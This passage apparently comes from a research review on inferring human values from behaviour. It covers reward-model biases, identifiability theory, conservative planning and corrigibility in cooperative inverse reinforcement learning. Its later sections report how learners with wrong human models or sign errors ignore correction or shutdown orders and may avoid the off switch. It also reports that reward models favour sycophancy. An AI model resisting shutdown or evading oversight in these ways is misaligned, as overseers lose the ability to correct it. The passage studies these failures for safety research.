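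A similar problem arises when developers combine labels that raters made for different purposes. In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. A standard model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A version that learned a range of possible scores for each answer, and ranked answers by the low end of that range, did so on 13.4%. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

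Conflicting labels may also push a reward model towards superficial features. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn features such as text format.

### Rater bias or too few labels?

To separate the two errors in a real reward model, researchers need to vary the number of labels and check what the raters favour. Wang and colleagues came close to doing this for answer length. They trained reward models of several sizes on up to 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, using readers' votes as labels.

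Voters favoured longer answers, but the models' predictions depended on length more than the votes did. This excess shrank as the researchers added data and used larger models, so part of the apparent length bias came from limited training and not from the voters. Early in training, the models correctly predicted 82% of the votes for the longer answer but only 57% of the votes for the shorter one. With more data, the second figure rose steadily while the first stayed about the same. More data can't remove the voters' own preference for longer answers, and the study doesn't show how much of that preference is bias and how much reflects better answers.

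With more data, the models became steadily better at detecting answers with deliberate errors or irrelevant content, but not at predicting subjective preferences, whether the labels came from Chatbot Arena users, trained experts or GPT-4. Wang and colleagues suspect that what the forum voters valued conflicted with what these raters valued. Adjusting for length and formatting changed the results considerably for the Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 labels but hardly at all for the experts' labels, which suggests that careful labelling reduces the influence of style.

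Reward models can also acquire biases that raters don't share. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more technical or more like a list, while trying to keep everything else the same. They compared the choices of reward models and AI judges with the majority view of three people on each pair. The models' choices differed from the majority view 39.4% of the time. On average, the added features correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

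One likely explanation is ambiguity in the training data. In a sample of that data, raters chose the answer with technical jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two answers used it. They may have preferred those answers for other reasons, but if jargon and quality usually occur together, a model trained on these choices could learn to reward either. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the rewritten answer lost, and disagreement with people fell to 32.5%. This is the same remedy as observing someone in a different environment, except that the researchers decided which answer should lose.

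In theory, raters' bias towards sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, carries over directly to the learned reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that if the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, with unlimited data it gives agreeing answers a higher average score than corrections exactly when the raters' average log-odds favour agreement. They also tested public reward models on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer. The models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made sycophancy more common, while on the others it became less common. The tests measured the bias in the finished reward models but not how much of it came from raters.

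Using AI raters doesn't necessarily help. In the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, AI judges chose the more flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Another option is to restrict what the reward model can learn. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) bases rewards on a written rubric, which makes it harder for the model to learn a bias that depends on something the rubric leaves out. The paper also suggests fixing whether some rubric items can raise or lower the reward, so that a developer could prevent sycophancy from raising an answer's score. This relies on the developer's judgement of what is a flaw, as do the added pairs in which the rewritten answer loses, and the comparisons alone can't confirm that judgement.

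## Should research go to identifiability theory or to modelling human error?

Researchers on all sides accept that models of human behaviour will stay imperfect, but they disagree about how much a better model would help. Those who expect a large benefit want more accurate models of human error. Researchers who doubt this favour identifiability theory, which studies what behaviour can reveal under any human model, and systems that cope with a wrong reward. Others would rather depend less on inferring values from behaviour.

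### The case for modelling human error

Chan and colleagues recommend that researchers stop assuming people are rational and work more on learning how they err. Their simulations suggest that a rough model of a bias is enough to avoid the worst inferences. They concede, however, that a learner needs a precise model to exploit the extra information that biased behaviour can carry.

They also suggest training people to demonstrate tasks more informatively, for example by acting short-sightedly. Later work by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gives reason for caution, since training people to choose the way a model assumes they do improved the inferred rewards under one model but made them worse under another.

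Hong and colleagues favour more work on human models too, because of their bound and experiments. The bound assumes that only one reward fits the data best. But they also call for algorithms that tolerate a wrong human model, and suggest that researchers may need to study ambiguity and errors in the reward together. Their priorities are therefore closer to Skalse and Abate's than the two teams' opposite conclusions suggest.

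Christiano, by contrast, expects ordinary progress in AI to produce systems that predict people fairly well and match experts, so he wants safety research to cover what that progress will leave out. He recommends that work on goal inference focus particularly on modelling human mistakes and on finding a policy better than the demonstrator's. He doubts that anyone can simply write down a model of those mistakes, so he also asks for theoretical work on this difficulty, which might suggest other approaches to test.

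Despite these doubts, Christiano calls goal inference a particularly promising approach to AI safety. Researchers can already build systems that infer what a user wants and help with it. If AI can act effectively in some area before it can infer people's goals there, that is a sign that control is falling behind.

### The case for identifiability theory

Skalse and Abate want to establish how accurate a human model must be before researchers can trust the rewards inferred with it. Until this is known, a psychologist who halves the error in a human model can't tell whether the inferred reward has become usable.

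Theorems about identifiability can also remain useful after a particular human model is replaced. A study of hyperbolic discounting covers one bias, whereas some of Skalse and Abate's theorems cover every continuous human model, or every model that computes behaviour from the standard action values. Skalse and Abate propose looking for more results that assume as little as possible about how people behave.

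Identifiability results can prevent wasted effort. Where ambiguity is the obstacle, a better model of human behaviour won't help, but the theory can show which environments would provide the missing data. The potential benefit is large because people produce far more ordinary behaviour than labelled comparisons, and most of it costs nothing to collect.

We can't use identifiability theory to choose which human models to consider, though. Armstrong and Mindermann's identifiability theorem, that any reward can explain any behaviour, shows that a learner needs an assumption about what counts as a mistake, but it doesn't supply one. Many of the other theorems describe only worst cases. For further work, Skalse and Abate list guarantees that hold with high probability, learning from finite data, and experiments. They also list hyperbolic discounting and loss aversion, so their own programme would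 benefit from better descriptions of how people behave.

### Robust and conservative methods

Until researchers have better guarantees, Skalse and Abate recommend using IRL cautiously and checking the inferred rewards carefully. They also suggest designing algorithms that tolerate a wrong model of human behaviour, combining behavioural data with other kinds of data, and using planning methods that allow for errors in the inferred reward.

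Viano and colleagues, for example, designed a more tolerant algorithm in 2021 for learners with a wrong transition function. Such algorithms can reduce the damage from a mistake, but they can't remove ambiguity in how people really behave.

A second source of data can expose a wrong model if the learner checks whether the sources agree before combining them. In the now-or-later example, a learner that wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.9 infers from 100 choices that the later reward is 0.69, with a standard error of 0.28. Suppose the person also reports that the later reward is worth 4, and the learner gives this report a standard error of 0.5. The usual method of combining estimates gives about 1.5, which is close to neither source, but its standard error of 0.25 is smaller than either source's. With 10,000 choices, the combined estimate is 0.70 and the report barely affects it. If the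 learner compares the two estimates first, it finds that they are almost six standard errors apart even with only 100 choices. This shows that something is wrong, but not which source to believe.

Conservative planning limits how far a system acts on a reward that may be wrong. Suppose a car has inferred rewards of −10 for the motorway, −12 for the ring road and −11 for the side streets. Its developer knows only that the true reward is within a STARC distance of 0.5. Moving journeys from the ring road to the motorway is an improvement under every reward within that distance, whereas moving them to the side streets is an improvement under the inferred reward but does harm under some of the others.

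A cautious car would therefore not make the second change. If the true rewards are −10, −12 and −14, as in the earlier example, this avoids a loss of 2 on each journey. But the car would also forgo a gain of 4 on each journey it could have moved from the side streets to the motorway, because some reward within the allowed distance makes that move a loss.

The method depends on knowing how large the error could be. If the possible distance reaches about 0.71, no change of route is certain to help. Even a slightly wrong discount factor makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5, and the distance may be much larger. Conservative planning therefore needs the bounds that researchers in identifiability theory are trying to find.

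Researchers also have to decide what being cautious means. Suppose the immediate reward is known to be 1, but a learner allows any discount factor from 0.5 to 1. For an assistant that plans with a discount factor of 0.9, "later" is worth between 0.36 and 2.92. The assistant picks "now" if it maximises its guaranteed reward. If it instead minimises its largest possible regret, it picks "later", because it could lose 1.92 by wrongly picking "now" but at most 0.64 by wrongly picking "later". If the learner considers only a discount factor of 0.9, the assistant picks "now" under either rule, because that assumption rules out every reward that would favour "later".

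### Relying less on inferred values

The fewer decisions a system bases on inferred values, the less accurate those inferences need to be. The system could keep to people's immediate aims, as *Ambitious vs narrow value learning* proposes, and ask them about the rest or help them deliberate. A comment on Christiano's post suggests that when a preference is unclear, a system should protect the person's ability to act for themselves, even if this satisfies their preferences less well.

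Some public research priorities are similar. In the research agenda of Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* prioritises testing forms of oversight that scale beyond direct human evaluation, including debate, in which AI systems argue against each other. *Learning Theory*, another part of the agenda, lists misspecified rewards and failures of human oversight among the reasons a model that did well in training might act unsafely elsewhere.

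These approaches still depend on assumptions about human error, because someone who judges a debate or answers a system's questions can be wrong, and researchers need to know when. But describing the mistakes people make when judging an argument is a smaller task than describing all the ways they fail to pursue their goals.

### When a system is uncertain about the wrong things

A system could also remain uncertain about what people want, which would give it a reason to accept correction. Researchers have studied this idea in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), where a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person knows. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* uses a simple game to explain the argument for corrigibility, the willingness to be corrected or switched off. The machine can take an action at once, propose it and let the person decide, or switch itself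 off. If the action is worth U and the person always judges correctly, proposing it is worth U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. The machine can't do better by acting at once or switching itself off, so it has no reason to avoid asking.

The argument weakens if people make mistakes. Suppose a machine assigns an 80% chance to an action being worth 1 and a 20% chance to it being worth −1, and a person tells it to stop. If the machine assumes that people judge wrongly 1% of the time, it lowers the chance that the action is good to about 4% and stops. If it assumes an error rate of 30%, it lowers the chance only to 63% and carries on. A machine that underestimates people's judgement may therefore ignore a correct instruction. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* adds that people find long plans harder to judge than single actions, so the machine has more reason to override them when the plan is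 complicated.

A wrong human model can also make the learner so confident in the wrong reward that a later correction doesn't change its choice. In the now-or-later example, a learner that assumed a discount factor of 0.9 and considered only two values for the later reward, 4 and 0.69, gave the true value, 4, a probability of about 0.1% after 10 choices. Suppose the person then tells the learner to pick "later" for them. Even if the learner believes that such instructions are right 90% of the time, the probability rises only to about 1%, so the learner still picks "now".

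The person would have to repeat the instruction three times to change the assistant's conclusion, assuming the assistant treats each repetition as independent evidence. After 100 choices, they would have to repeat it 30 times, so collecting more behaviour under the wrong model makes the assistant harder to correct. With the correct discount factor, the assistant would have been unsure after 10 choices, and one instruction would have raised the probability of the true value to about 92%.

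Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives a more drastic example, with a mistake in the reward formula. A system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the other half. One system in ten has a programming error that reverses a sign, so it calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Because both values are greater than 1, the faulty system takes the risky action whatever it learns about the person, and ignores an order to shut down. These losses make the average outcome negative, however well people instruct their systems. Carey notes that a wrong prior could cause the same problem, and that a wrong discount factor could cause related ones.

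The obvious remedies only partly work. Forcing the system to obey a shutdown order raises the average outcome to 0.9, but a faulty system will, if it can, avoid the situation where people could give the order. A large reward for shutting down makes even a sound system shut down. If the reward exactly equals what the system would have received otherwise, its behaviour depends on trivial considerations, such as a gain of 0.01 from avoiding the off switch.

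Under another proposal, the system follows instructions during a trial period, and does so permanently if its model predicted those instructions badly. Carey objects that this fails if the system also misunderstands the effects of its own actions. A learner with the wrong discount factor could also pass such a test, since it can perfectly fit the choices it has seen.

Carey therefore recommends looking for systems that obey a shutdown order under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified component works. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly makes deference a separate objective instead of a result of uncertainty about the reward. The system has five objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, being truthful, having low impact, and doing the task. The paper proves a bound on the probability that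 the system violates any of the safety objectives, even if it learns each objective with a small error. Researchers would still have to keep those errors small, but they would no longer need an accurate account of everything a person values.

Deference also has a practical drawback, because a household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be almost useless. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* suggests that partial deference may be enough to prevent disasters, since the machines in its examples usually wait or look for more information instead of carrying out an action the person has rejected. But a robot that asks only when it is unsure needs to be unsure at the right times, which depends on its model of human behaviour.

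### What one more result would change

The table compares the four programmes.

| Programme | What another result could change | How researchers can measure progress | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling human error | How a learner interprets people who have a particular bias | Accuracy of inferred rewards, in tasks where the true reward is known | Data that can distinguish the remaining rewards |
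| Identifiability theory | Which data to collect, and which guarantees to stop seeking | Proofs, and how many rewards still fit | A set of human models that includes a good one |
| Robust and conservative methods | How far a system acts on an inferred reward | Value lost when simulated people depart from the model | A limit on the error in the reward |
| Relying less on inferred values | When a system asks, waits or shuts down | Whether it accepts correction in tests | A view of when people's instructions are wrong, or a fixed rule of deference |

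Progress is easier to verify in identifiability theory, because other mathematicians can check a proof. It is harder to tell how much a worst-case theorem matters for real people. Work on human error is clearly relevant to them, but researchers can rarely check the inferred rewards against true ones.

In the now-or-later example, either programme could settle the assistant's decision if the immediate reward is known. Suppose psychologists established that the person's discount factor is between 0.45 and 0.55. The later reward would then be between about 3.0 and 5.5, and the assistant should pick "later" anywhere in that range. An identifiability theorist would instead recommend observing choices at another delay, but whether those choices settle the decision depends on how the person discounts, which is a question for psychologists.

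If the immediate reward is also unknown, many pairs of rewards fit the person's choices even when the discount factor is known exactly, so the learner needs choices at another delay regardless of what psychologists discover. Neither research programme can establish whether the person's impatience is a mistake. Someone has to judge that, and the person concerned may be the best one to ask.
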